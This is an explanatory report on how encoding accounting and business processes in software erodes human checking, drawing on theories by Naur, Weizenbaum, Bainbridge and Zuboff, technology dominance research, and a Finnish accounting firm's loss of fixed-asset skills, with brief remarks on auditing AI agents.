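# How encoding business processes in software weakened human auditing, and what this implies for AI agents

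## What it takes to check a business process

A business process is a repeated sequence of steps an organisation follows to produce a result, such as paying a supplier or closing the month's accounts. Clerks used to carry out most of these steps with paper forms and ledgers. Software now carries out many of them, often inside an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, a shared system that runs finance, payroll, purchasing and similar processes. Some organisations have also begun to give this work to AI agents, which use an AI model and software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction between steps.

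A person is still responsible for the result, such as the accountant who signs the tax return or the manager who releases the payments. Auditing, in the broad sense, is how these people find out whether a process did what it should. It includes a clerk's daily check of the invoices as well as the formal yearly audit of a company's accounts. Software has improved some of this checking, but it has also meant that the people responsible may never apply the rules themselves and may lose track of what the rules are.

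### How rules become software

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, sets the rules for such checks in those agencies in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). GAO describes business processes as turning inputs into outputs through a series of transactions or activities. Encoding a process means writing its rules and steps into software, which then carries them out.

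Companies usually encode a process in software in layers. Somebody first writes requirements, for instance "write off every machine in equal parts over five years". Whoever installs the system then configures it by choosing among options the vendor has built. For example, Microsoft's documentation for Finnish users of its business software describes two common methods of writing off an asset, only one of which posts its result to the general ledger, the company's master record of its accounts. According to the same page, Finnish tax law requires the company to calculate the difference between the two and post that as well. Where no option fits, programmers write custom code.

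Software also needs patches later because the rules outside the company keep changing. Companies in Finland can normally write off machinery against tax at up to 25% a year, but for 2020 to 2025 they could claim up to 50% on new equipment, according to the Finnish Tax Administration's *Purchase prices of assets, deducted fully or through depreciation*. A program with 25% built in would have needed one change when the higher limit began and another when it ended. GAO expects agencies to authorise, document and test every such change and to have someone independent review it. Even so, after ten years the rule in force can be spread across an old requirements document, settings, custom code and several patches, and there may be no single one that describes it correctly.

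### What the written rules leave out

The requirements were probably incomplete from the start. For *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, Suchman (1983) taped the staff of a corporate accounting office at work in the summer of 1979. The office had a seven-step procedure for paying suppliers, which a programmer could encode without much trouble: (1) purchasing issues an order and sends accounting a copy; (2) accounting files it; (3) the receiving department ticks off the goods as they arrive and sends its own copy to accounting; (4) the supplier's invoice comes by post and a clerk matches it with the two papers on file; (5) the clerk checks price, quantity, sales tax and account numbers; (6) if everything agrees, payment goes ahead; and (7) the clerk files the papers behind a copy of the cheque.

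Then an overdue invoice arrived for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The clerk could not find the order. The receiving papers showed that all eight items had been delivered, but the paid file held invoices only for items 3 and 8, and the supplier said the overdue invoice was the last one. So the office seemed to owe for six items, while the supplier was asking for payment for only two. The clerk and her supervisor searched the files until the clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was a second page, and that the first page was missing. The second page showed $117 of sales tax, too much for the three units of item 8 it listed. The missing page must therefore have covered items 1, 2, 4 and 5, which the office had already paid for. The supervisor told the clerk to call the supplier and offer to pay for items 6 and 7 in return for a copy of the first page.

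The seven steps don't include inferring a lost page from a tax figure. Suchman argues that a procedure sets out the intended result, while staff decide case by case how to reach it, sometimes completing the record after they have acted. If a designer treats the seven steps as the whole job, staff are left to investigate problems like the lost page before they enter anything. Suchman offered this single episode from one office only as suggestive, but something like it probably happens in nearly every office.

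Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use in their work but have not written down and often cannot fully state. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from asset accounting, where an accountant may know what it means to write off an asset, which a textbook can teach, and still not know how to do it. Experienced staff who are asked by an analyst to describe their job are likely to describe the part that a textbook could teach.

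### The main forms of checking

The clerk was reconciling the order, the receiving slip and the invoice, which means comparing independent records of the same thing and explaining every difference. The usual example is reconciling a ledger with a bank statement. The check works mainly because the records are independent. The supplier wrote the invoice and the company's receiving department marked off the goods on the slip, so a mistake in one was unlikely to turn up in the other. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States, applies the same reasoning in *AS 1105*, its standard on evidence. *AS 1105* ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company above evidence that comes only from inside it. If the same program produces both records, their agreement is fairly weak evidence that they are right.

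Under a maker-checker control, one person enters a transaction and at least one other must approve it. GAO's wider version, segregation of duties, assigns different people to authorise a transaction, record it, review it, and handle the money or goods. Software enforces this well because it can stop one login from doing two of these jobs. GAO acknowledges that two employees can still defeat the control by colluding. It also fails if the approver clicks without reading.

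Recalculation means doing the sum again. The PCAOB distinguishes it from reperformance, in which the auditor independently carries out the whole procedure or control that company staff performed. An auditor who only recalculates doesn't check whether the formula was the right one to use.

In an exception review, software tests every transaction against a set of rules and people look at those it flags, such as an invoice for more than the order price. This lets a few people cover a very large number of transactions. GAO considers automated controls generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less open to human error. That seems right for errors that somebody foresaw, but reviewers never see the errors that nobody wrote a rule for.

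Internal auditors are an organisation's own staff or contractors who test whether its other checks work. External auditors come from outside the organisation. American public companies must by law have independent auditors examine their financial statements every year. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) describes these auditors as accountants who examine evidence "on a test basis", meaning a selection of it. They can also test every item when they can automate the test. When the company itself produced the evidence, the PCAOB lets auditors test either that information or the company's controls over it, including controls built into its software. An external audit may therefore rely partly on the company's internal checks and miss problems that those checks miss.

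### Record, knowledge, authority

Each of these checks needs a record of what happened, knowledge of what should have happened, and the authority and time to object.

An audit trail is the record that lets someone trace a result back to the transactions, rules and people behind it. Finland's *Accounting Act 1336/1997* (English translation, Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, 2017) defines the term in law. A company must keep its books so that anyone can easily follow the links between transactions, vouchers (the dated, numbered documents that prove them), ledger entries and financial statements "in both directions". An auditor can start from an invoice and find where it ended up, or start from a total and find the invoices behind it. The same duty covers regular reports to the tax authorities. Once software does the calculating, a useful trail also has to show which version of which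 rule produced the amount, because a clerk who can trace a figure to its invoice may still not know how it was calculated.

The record shows only what happened, so a checker has to learn what should have happened from somewhere else. The clerk Suchman described worked out the answer from an incomplete file because she knew roughly how much tax three units of item 8 should carry. Without that knowledge, someone could have had the complete file in order and still not found the answer.

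Checking also takes authority and time. The supervisor could decide what the office would pay and what it would ask for in return, and the two of them could spend a long session on a single invoice. A clerk with a daily quota and no say over payments might have noticed the same missing page and paid anyway. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) treats this as a matter of structure and says that the head of internal audit needs direct and unrestricted access to senior management and the board to be independent.

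When a check fails, the right remedy depends on which of these is missing. Better logs don't help a clerk who cannot interpret them, and if nobody acts on the clerk's objections, training won't help either.

### An example: one machine, two schedules

Suppose a Finnish company that owns no other machines buys one for 10,000 euros and claims no temporary tax concession. It cannot deduct the whole price from the first year's profit, so it spreads the cost over the machine's years of use, which accountants call depreciation. In its accounts, it deducts a planned 2,000 euros a year for five years. For tax, it claims the maximum, which is 25% of the remaining value each year: 2,500 euros in the first year, then 25% of 7,500, then 25% of 5,625, and so on.

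| Year | Accounts, this year | Tax, this year | Accounts, total | Tax, total | Difference (tax minus accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,875 | 4,000 | 4,375 | 375 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 1,406 | 6,000 | 5,781 | −219 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1,055 | 8,000 | 6,836 | −1,164 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 791 | 10,000 | 7,627 | −2,373 |

To see why the last column has to be tracked, a clerk must know that there are two schedules and that the tax percentage applies to the remaining value, not the price. The clerk must also know that the company may deduct the extra 500 euros in year one only if it enters them in its own books, in an account that the Finnish Tax Administration calls the "depreciation difference". In year two the planned charge is 125 euros more than the tax limit, so the balance on that account falls to 375. In year three the planned charge exceeds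 the limit by 594 euros, which uses up the 375 and leaves 219 that the company has charged in its accounts but cannot yet deduct. A different rule then applies, under which the company reports the unused amount on a separate form, 12A, and can claim it in a later year when the tax limit exceeds the charge in the books. By the end of year five the machine stands at zero in the accounts, but 2,373 euros of its cost have not yet been deducted, and the company may never claim them if nobody has kept count.

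Now suppose the clerk leaves the difference out. Anyone who recalculates the 2,000 will get the same figure, and the 2,500 is also right. The list of assets agrees with the ledger, since both follow the five-year plan. An approver sees an ordinary depreciation entry with a proper voucher. An exception report has nothing to flag because the error is a missing entry, and an auditor who picks recorded entries and traces them back won't find it. The statements lack what the PCAOB calls completeness, which means that they include every transaction and account that they should. To test for it, a person needs an expectation from outside the report. The Finnish Tax Administration's form for 2025 has separate lines for the increase, the decrease and the balance of the difference. But some companies have no difference to declare, so an empty line is suspicious only to someone who knows that this company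 should have a figure there.

In a real company the error is harder to see, because Finnish tax law pools all machinery into one sum, including each new purchase. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a Finnish firm whose accountants missed such an adjustment for two years. They note that differences left to build up become hard to trace.

Conventional software with fixed rules handles the same case the same way every time, so a person who has verified the rules has good reason to trust the next run until somebody changes the program. An AI agent chooses its own steps and may choose differently next time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 models five times on each task. The agents mostly took similar kinds of action but varied the order, which complicates auditing for compliance. The outcome can also change. In *A Trust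 Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 of them every time.

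## Theories of why automation weakens or strengthens checking

When a conventional program changes, somebody has to understand its rules well enough to verify them again. Several theories try to explain why that understanding might have been lost by then, and they differ mainly about who loses it. But there is also a good theoretical case that encoding a process makes it easier to check.

### When the builders leave

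In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the understanding the programmers gain, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Programmers who have the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the outside world, why it is written as it is, and how best to fit in a new requirement. To fit it in, they must see which existing feature it resembles. Naur thought nobody could write down criteria for such a resemblance, any more than for the resemblance between two faces.

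His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One group wrote it, and a second group wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated program text, long written discussions of the design and the first group's personal advice. Even so, several of the additions it proposed ignored what the compiler's structure could already do, and would have ruined that structure. The first group spotted these at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

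In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It can keep producing useful results, and the loss shows only when someone requests a change that nobody can make intelligently. Depreciation software would still calculate correctly long after its programmers had left, but when the tax limit changed, somebody would have trouble finding everything in the program that depended on the old figure. Naur's account therefore predicts that errors will cluster around changes in systems whose builders have gone. It also predicts that better documentation will prevent few of these errors, because newcomers would have to work alongside people who already know the system.

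Naur called it "strictly impossible" to recover a program's theory from documents alone, but then advised trying it only in unusual cases, because it is costly and may produce a different theory. The weaker claim, that recovery is costly and unreliable, is more plausible and still describes a serious problem. His evidence was a couple of cases he knew at first or second hand, both about programmers. But the accountants who told the programmers what the software had to do presumably hold part of the theory too, and they also leave.

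Keeping the builders may not be enough if the system is very large. Weizenbaum (1972) argued in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* that when teams build a gigantic system over many years, no person or small group can understand it by the time it comes into use. He developed the argument in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Weizenbaum (1975) described how systems built without a plan get into this state. When something fails, a programmer patches it so that the visible trouble goes away. Without a general theory of the whole system, programmers can find out how its parts affect each other only piecemeal, by experiment.

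Weizenbaum expected organisations to end up making decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly or could change, since any substantial change would probably break the system. He also thought people would stop feeling responsible for the results. If he is right, even the current maintainers of a large patched system should often be unable to explain a particular result.

He made an exception for programs that rest on an explicit theory, such as Mathlab, which did applied mathematics. A user who thinks Mathlab's answer is wrong, and has ruled out a programming error, must be disputing a specific piece of mathematics and can argue on those terms. Accounting software is probably somewhere in between, since depreciation has a published rule behind it but an old approval routine may have only a series of patches.

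How understandable a system is also depends on who is trying to understand it. Rosenberg's (1980) master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, which Weizenbaum supervised, gives the example of an airline reservation system that is clear to the clerks who use it daily but very hard to follow for the analysts who have to modify it. In accounting, programmers may be able to follow the code without knowing whether the tax rule is right, while accountants know the rule but can't read the code, so neither group can check the system alone.

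### When the operators stop practising

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about the people who run a system, mostly in the control rooms of industrial plants. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over gets harder because skills decline without practice, so an experienced operator who has only monitored for years may now be an inexperienced one. People also recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process works mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Yet operators have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to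 have. This implies that checking would look fine for years and then get worse as those former manual operators retired.

Experiments have shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer effectively monitor a display on which very little happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log helps little, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also watch less carefully when a system has worked well for a long time, which researchers now call automation complacency.

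If the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable overall. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, since it's then unclear what the operator should judge the decisions by.

Only part of Bainbridge's argument applies to office work. A plant operator may have minutes or seconds to respond, while an accountant closing the month usually has days and can reopen the files. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Her argument about knowledge does seem to apply, because an accountant who hasn't calculated a depreciation difference for six years may have forgotten how to do it, or that there should be one.

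Her remedies included a short period of manual control in each shift and practice on simulators. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until the fault is out of control. Accounting software that automatically writes off small mismatches between invoices and payments could hide a growing problem in the same way.

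### The theory of technology dominance

Accounting researchers Arnold and Sutton published the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to describe how professionals such as auditors and tax advisers use decision aids, which is software that advises them. According to *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022), the theory originally aimed to explain why large professional firms had nearly given up on such systems only a decade after promoting them.

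A person relies on an aid to the extent that its workings and output enter into their own decision. The theory treats reliance as a function of four conditions:

reliance = f(task experience, task complexity, familiarity, cognitive fit)

- Task experience is how much of the task the person has done before, and how far they have formed their own ways of solving it.
- Task complexity is how heavily the task taxes the person's mental abilities.
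- Familiarity is how comfortable the person is with the aid, from using it or from training.
- Cognitive fit is how closely the aid's way of working through the task matches the way an expert normally would.

Whether the other three conditions matter depends on the person's experience. *How Much Automation Is Too Much?* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2018) explains that people with little experience rely on the aid regardless, because they have no other feasible way to do the task. Experienced people rely on it only when the task is complex enough to be worth the trouble, they know the aid, and it works through the problem roughly as they would.

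This part of the theory has fairly good support. Sutton and colleagues cite one experiment, by Hampton in 2005, that tested all four conditions together. It supported all of them except familiarity, which Hampton could not assess because every participant rated the aid as highly familiar. A later study of over 100,000 credit-risk assessments supported all four, although it measured the complexity of the aid rather than the task. Whether staff would choose to use the aid may matter less now, since many firms require it.

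Whether relying on a decision aid does harm depends on the user's expertise. The aid contains expert knowledge that a novice lacks, but the novice still has to gather and interpret the input data, may get them wrong, and then can't tell whether the answer is reasonable. The theory therefore predicts that less expert users of an expert-level aid run a greater risk of making bad decisions. When the user's expertise matches the aid's, relying on it should improve decisions. Arnold and Sutton imagined such an aid as an "electronic colleague" that exchanges suggestions with the expert. In a 2004 study of insolvency practitioners that Sutton and colleagues describe, an aid made novices' judgements more biased and experts' judgements less biased.

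The theory also predicts that long use leads to deskilling, the gradual loss of, or failure to develop, the knowledge needed to do or judge a task that software performs. Experts lose knowledge because they stop using it, and novices never build it because they only enter the data and read off the answer. Sutton and colleagues point out that eventually every user has little expertise and has to rely on the system. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues later modelled this process as a feedback loop. Arnold and Sutton expected the whole profession to suffer too, because practitioners who all learn from the same system have fewer different ideas to argue about.

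In a maker-checker control, if the person who approves an entry learned the work on the same system as the person who made it, neither may know what a correct entry looks like. The second signature then adds little checking.

### What the 2022 extension adds

The 1998 theory has little detail on why users stop thinking for themselves. Sutton and colleagues add explanations from other fields, starting with automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence against it. Automation researchers distinguish omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, from commission errors, where they follow wrong advice without checking it. In one study of diagnostic software, physicians dropped their own diagnosis if it wasn't among the options on the screen, and in 5.2% of all cases they dropped a correct diagnosis.

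Another mechanism comes from research on teams. Members of a good team remember who knows what, and each contributes some knowledge. By contrast, people who use a search engine tend to remember only where to find the answer, and finding it quickly makes them overestimate their own knowledge. Sutton and colleagues expect the same of novices who use decision aids, especially aids that lead the user through fixed steps. Novices put their effort into completing the steps, so they learn the surface of the task but not how its parts relate.

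The extension implies a risk in systems that let experts choose when to take part. Such systems may work well at first, but experts who are busy and trust the system will probably opt out more and more often, and after a long enough break they are close to novices again. Experts could therefore stop doing an optional review without anyone deciding to abolish it.

The extension also predicts that experts will lose less skill if they can see how the system uses information and reaches its conclusions, and more if it uses AI techniques that nobody can explain. But the evidence on explanations is mixed. Experts in one experiment relied more on an aid when its explanations were better, which helps only if the aid is right. In another experiment, there was no sign that experts looked at the information about how the aid worked.

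In a smaller change, the extension replaces cognitive fit with "cognitive congruence", which depends on whether the user believes the aid works as an expert would. This is more realistic, since few users know the best method. It also means an experienced accountant could come to rely on a system whose method is familiar but wrong.

Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence they borrow comes from warning systems and internet search, and that researchers still need to test whether it holds for decision aids. They also repeat a claim that internet use shrinks the part of the brain that handles memory. The theory doesn't depend on this claim, which is much harder to believe than the rest.

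### How encoding can strengthen checking

A programmer can't encode a rule until somebody has stated it, even if clerks have applied it for years without anyone writing it down. Once the rule is stated, other people can object to it. Two clerks who have been treating the same kind of machine differently may find out only when the analyst asks them how they do it. Naur would reply that the program contains the rule but not the understanding behind it. That suggests the benefit of stating the rules is greatest when the system is new and the people who argued about them are still there.

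Software records should last longer than paper ones. Software can log who entered what and when as a by-product of doing the work, whereas a paper trail depends on clerks filing every page. In the office Suchman studied, a clerk and her supervisor had to search for a long time because of one lost page.

Encoding also lets a company test every transaction, where its auditors used to test a sample. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 invoices a company pays in a year are duplicates that an auditor would recognise on sight. If the auditor picks 60 invoices at random, the chance of missing all 20 duplicates is about (1 − 60/10,000)²⁰, or 89%. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, the auditor would need to check about 1,400. A program can compare all 10,000 and list every pair with the same supplier, invoice number and amount. It will miss a duplicate whose invoice number somebody typed differently,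 unless the test allows for such differences.

Errors in conventional software are also consistent. A program with the wrong depreciation rate miscalculates depreciation for every machine that rate applies to, so one well-chosen test case exposes the error, while a tired clerk's slip affects one entry and could be anywhere. But if the test takes the rate from the same wrong table as the software, it will miss the error even if it checks every transaction. This is a shared-error failure, in which several checks miss the same fault because they all rely on the same mistaken belief or source.

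Some lost skills are obsolete, such as working out 25% of 5,625 by hand. A reasonable test of whether a skill still matters is whether people would need it to keep working if the software stopped, to notice an implausible result, or to specify a change. By that test, accountants no longer need to do the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know that there are two depreciation schedules. However, accountants may have learned about the two schedules by doing the arithmetic. If Bainbridge is right that such knowledge develops only through use, a company that drops the arithmetic has to find another way to teach people about the schedules.

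Even a real loss may be worth accepting. Sutton and colleagues cite Susskind and Susskind's argument that automating professional work makes it affordable to many more people, and they allow that designing new systems could also advance a profession's knowledge.

### Automating and informating

In her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, Shoshana Zuboff explained how the same technology could weaken or strengthen people's grasp of their work. Computers automate work when they take over people's actions. They also "informate" it, in her word, when they turn those actions into information that people can study. Zuboff's best-known cases were pulp mills, where operators who had judged the process by sight, smell and touch moved into control rooms and worked from figures on a screen. They had to learn to infer from the figures what was happening in the mill.

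Whether operators learned what the data meant depended largely on management. A company that wanted only to cut staff had little reason to teach them. Some managers also had a reason to keep the data to themselves, because their authority came partly from knowing things the operators did not.

An accounting system can likewise post the depreciation difference overnight and show the accountant only the total. Or it can post the same entry, show both schedules and the running balance, and prompt the accountant to explain any unexpected movement. Zuboff's distinction implies that checking depends less on how much work the software does than on what staff can see, whether they have learned to interpret it and whether they are allowed to act on it. This claim is hard to test because after any failure one can say that the company should have informated more.

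### Observations that would tell the theories apart

The number of errors that staff find is poor evidence by itself. If it falls after a company installs new software, there may be fewer errors or there may be less checking. A researcher needs to know how many errors were there, either by planting some or by having someone independent redo the work. With that information, the theories predict different patterns:

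| What a researcher finds | Theory it supports |
|---|---|
| Planted errors slip through mainly after rule changes, in systems whose builders have left, even if staff still practise the task | Naur |
| The builders are still there but cannot explain particular results from a large, patched system | Weizenbaum |
| Detection falls with the time since staff last did the task by hand, including among experienced staff | Bainbridge |
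| Novices do worse with the aid than without it from the start, while experts do better | Technology dominance |
| Detection differs between companies with the same software, according to what staff can see and act on | Zuboff |
| Staff find more of the planted errors than before, including kinds that no automated test covers | The case for encoding |

Several patterns could appear together. Bainbridge's argument and the theory of technology dominance are especially hard to separate after long use of the software, because both predict that experienced staff will lose skill. If a company then switches off the software and finds that its staff can't do the task, that is evidence for both. The two are easier to separate in the first weeks of use, before staff have had time to lose skill.

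Most of these theories are about missing knowledge, so a researcher should also test for other causes of failed checking. If staff who missed a planted error find it once they have the complete file, the cause was an incomplete record. If they still miss it but a retired colleague finds it in the same file, they lacked the knowledge. If they tell the researcher in private that they saw the error but didn't think it worth raising with their manager, they lacked the authority or the will to object.

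## Field studies of accountants and auditors who relied on software

In 2015, the Finnish accounting firm whose accountants missed a depreciation adjustment for two years took away the software they relied on. The firm didn't intend this as a test, but removing software is one way to find out what people still know. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) explains how the accountants came to miss the adjustment.

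### How the researchers found the case

The firm had nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units kept the books of other companies, including energy companies with large and complicated assets. In November 2016 the researchers interviewed 13 accountants and managers there about automation in general. Three of the accountants mentioned they were struggling with fixed-asset accounting, which means tracking machines, buildings and other long-lived property and writing off their cost. The firm had recently removed the software that had done this for them.

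The researchers then focused on this problem. They went back to the people it affected and also interviewed two managers at the company that sold the software and a director of the national association of accounting firms. By September 2020 they had done 25 interviews with 16 people, lasting almost 25 hours in total. When they asked accountants about their skills, they avoided the term "skill erosion" until the interviewee brought it up. The interviewees' names below are the researchers' pseudonyms.

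### Seven years with hardly an error

Until 2008 the accountants did much of the fixed-asset work by hand, because the firm's ERP system did not fit the national tax rules. Then the firm bought a specialised program. An accountant entered each asset's cost and chose a depreciation method. The program calculated the depreciation for the accounts and for tax, allocated the difference between the two, and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form. The vendor updated the program whenever the law changed and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask.

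The reports improved. Before 2008 they often contained errors or unclear items, so the accountants regularly had to deal with the tax office. Afterwards this contact fell to a minimum. The accountants had more time for other work and liked the program. Over the years they came to trust it so much that they stopped questioning its figures. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, told the researchers there had been no danger in this, because the program worked.

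### What happened after the firm removed the program

In 2015 senior managers moved all the accounting to one standard system and dropped both the general accounting system and the asset program, not realising how much the asset program did. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to doing most of that work in Excel.

In their 2018 paper on the same firm, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that the accountants asked for certain features in the new system. Managers did not consider all of these requests, but the accountants also couldn't list everything the old program had done for them. One accountant recalled that the people planning the new system left out what they called a "luxury feature", without knowing that it allocated the depreciation differences.

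So nobody booked the differences. As with the machine in the earlier example, every entry the accountants made could be correct while the entry for the differences was missing. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking why the balance sheets did not match. The firm had to call in consultants from the old program's vendor, who calculated the differences with an Excel model and produced correct tax reports. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures now.

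The two papers differ on some details. In the 2018 version, the accountants noticed the mismatch themselves about a year after the change, and the firm had used the program for over a decade, not seven years as in the other paper. Who noticed matters because an accountant who spots a missing adjustment without prompting must still know something about it. But in both versions, the error went unnoticed for months.

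The accountants mainly lacked knowledge. The records were good enough for the consultants to work out the differences. Lack of authority played a smaller part. The accountants later pleaded for the new system to handle fixed assets automatically, and managers refused because they thought the accountants should be able to do this themselves. But nobody could have objected to losing the allocation function without knowing it existed. Carol, who ran the unit and knew fixed-asset accounting well, once asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant replied that they came from the program's report.

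### The model, loop by loop

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill with a diagram of feedback loops. They started from a pattern the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden", in which a quick fix relieves a problem but makes the lasting solution harder to reach. Someone short of sleep, for example, may drink coffee and go on sleeping badly. At the accounting firm, fixed-asset work was slow and difficult. The program was the quick fix, and the lasting solution was to get good at the work.

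The model has four loops. A balancing loop works against a change, while a reinforcing loop makes it larger.

| Loop | Type | How it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | Balancing | Burdensome work → staff pay close attention to it → after a delay, more skill → less burden |
| Reliance | Balancing | Burdensome work → staff rely on the software → less burden at once |
| Individual skill erosion | Reinforcing | Reliance → complacent staff → less attention → less skill → more burden → more reliance |
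| Organisational skill erosion | Reinforcing | Reliance → better performance → complacent managers → less pressure to keep skills up → less attention → less skill → more burden → more reliance |

To some extent, the accountants stopped paying attention to the steps the software carried out, to changes in the rules, and to the results. They rarely looked at how the program reached its figures. Amy often stopped listening in training sessions because the program would take account of any new rule anyway. Mary copied the program's suggested answers into her replies to the tax office without thinking much about them. The accountants also submitted tax reports they had not examined, although they were legally responsible for them.

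The managers' loop is the model's main addition to the theory of technology dominance, which is mostly about the individual user. Managers saw the same staff getting more done with fewer errors, so they had no business reason to insist on training. The accountants' team leader, John, said that nobody at the time recognised that skills might be slipping. If the model is right, telling staff to stay alert isn't enough, because the managers who could give them time to practise have the same reasons as staff to think that all is well.

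The model has one doubtful link, in which losing skill makes the work more burdensome and so pushes staff to rely on the software even more. While the program was running, the accountants' work felt no harder, because they weren't doing the part they had forgotten. They felt the burden only after the firm removed the program, when they could no longer rely on it. Success and complacency are probably enough to explain what happened up to 2015. The link makes more sense for the firm as a whole, since a firm whose staff have lost a skill depends more on its software vendor and will find it harder to leave.

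The model also gives the direction of each effect but not its size or speed, so a manager can't use it to work out how long a skill will last. The researchers showed it to two focus groups, in November 2022 and January 2023, each with two people from an accounting company that had not been part of the study. All four recognised the problem and thought the model described it well. However, they had read a summary of the model beforehand, and finding an explanation convincing is only weak evidence that it is correct.

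### Two safeguards the firm already had

This happened even though the firm's software included explanations of what it did and somebody was responsible for preserving the knowledge, which are the safeguards anyone would probably suggest.

An accountant could press the F1 key to see the steps behind whatever the program was doing, or have the program produce a spreadsheet showing how it had calculated a particular value. The accountants seldom used these features because they saw little practical value in them. The researchers think the explanations may even have increased reliance, because knowing they were there was reassuring. In their 2018 paper, they suggested that the explanations might have been too easy to ignore and that managers might have needed to enforce their use.

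The firm had also appointed one accountant as the "key user" of the program, who attended courses outside the firm and then taught the others. The courses were compulsory only for the key user, and nobody tested what the rest of the team knew. The key user was unhappy about the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards, so the firm lost its expert when it needed one. Having an expert available may also have made the others less likely to learn.

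The firm did not require staff to read the explanations or listen to the designated expert, so these results don't show that explanations or experts are useless. They are still evidence against the idea that transparency alone will preserve staff's skills, because the accountants had access to the program's reasoning for seven years and lost the skill anyway.

### How the accountants relearned the work

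The explanations became useful once the accountants had a reason to read them. They studied the old program's manual, looked up long-standing clients in a version of the program they could still open offline, and exported its spreadsheets to work out how it had reached its figures. This was enough for fairly simple cases. For harder ones, they read the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments and paid the vendor's consultants.

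The firm held workshops where the accountants solved example cases, and sent them on Chamber of Commerce courses, which were now compulsory. The accountants wrote manuals so that they wouldn't lose the knowledge again. Carol also changed the team leader's role from telling people what was right and wrong to helping only when the team could not find the answer itself.

By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to drop the program, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Mary said the whole process had become clearer and she no longer had to keep looking things up. The firm then tried again to automate some of the repetitive steps, this time with staff who understood them.

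Relearning took a lot of staff time. Sue, who had mostly done ordinary bookkeeping, now spent most of her time on fixed assets, which she disliked. Relearning also depended partly on luck, since the old data still existed, the vendor was still in business and Carol knew the subject. A firm without these advantages could have taken much longer. The evidence that skills recovered again comes from interviews, as nobody tested the accountants before, during or after.

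### How much one case can support

Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves, and they described changes that happened over several years without their noticing. Their accounts agree with each other and with those of their colleagues. But after an embarrassing failure, people may overestimate how careless they were, or how skilled they had been beforehand.

The four accountants had gaps in their knowledge for different reasons. Sue had plenty of experience with fixed assets, so she is the clearest example of forgetting. Amy and Mary joined at around the time the program arrived and knew the standard cases, but had never learned the finer points. According to the 2018 paper, one accountant had never done the work by hand. Regular practice might have helped Sue, but the newer accountants needed somebody to teach them.

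The missing adjustment might also have been an ordinary mistake in switching systems. Even accountants who knew the work well could have assumed that the new system handled the differences. This probably explains part of the first year's error, but not why the accountants still needed consultants and months of training after they knew what was missing.

A harder problem is that the case shows what staff could do without the program, not what they would have noticed while it was running. The program made so few errors that staff had little to catch. John thought that if it had ever miscalculated, an odd number would not have alarmed people who had lost their know-how. He is probably right, since the accountants said they had stopped examining the reports, but nobody tested this.

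The case also cannot show how common such losses are. Penttinen told Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*, that the researchers learned of this one from a passing remark. He described the program as "too perfect" for anyone to see a problem while it was in use, and said that firms rarely let researchers study their failures. To find out how common the losses are, researchers could make the comparison proposed in the 2018 paper, between similar firms that used the same program, some of which have since dropped it.

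Even at this firm, the program may have been worth having. It produced several years of better reports, against perhaps two years of errors and a difficult period of relearning. In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and blames his team's complacency. The firm might have kept most of the benefit if it had required the later training from the start.

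### Knowledge lost in other software projects

Other researchers reached different conclusions about enterprise software. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite a study by Sayed in which using an ERP system did not make employees less skilled, and one by Orellana in which employees came to know less about the task but more about the system, which made up for the loss. These findings are compatible with the Finnish case. Sue and her colleagues knew how to operate the old program, which was enough until the firm replaced it and that knowledge lost most of its value. If this is typical, the danger is greatest when an organisation changes systems, and a study of people using a stable system will miss it.

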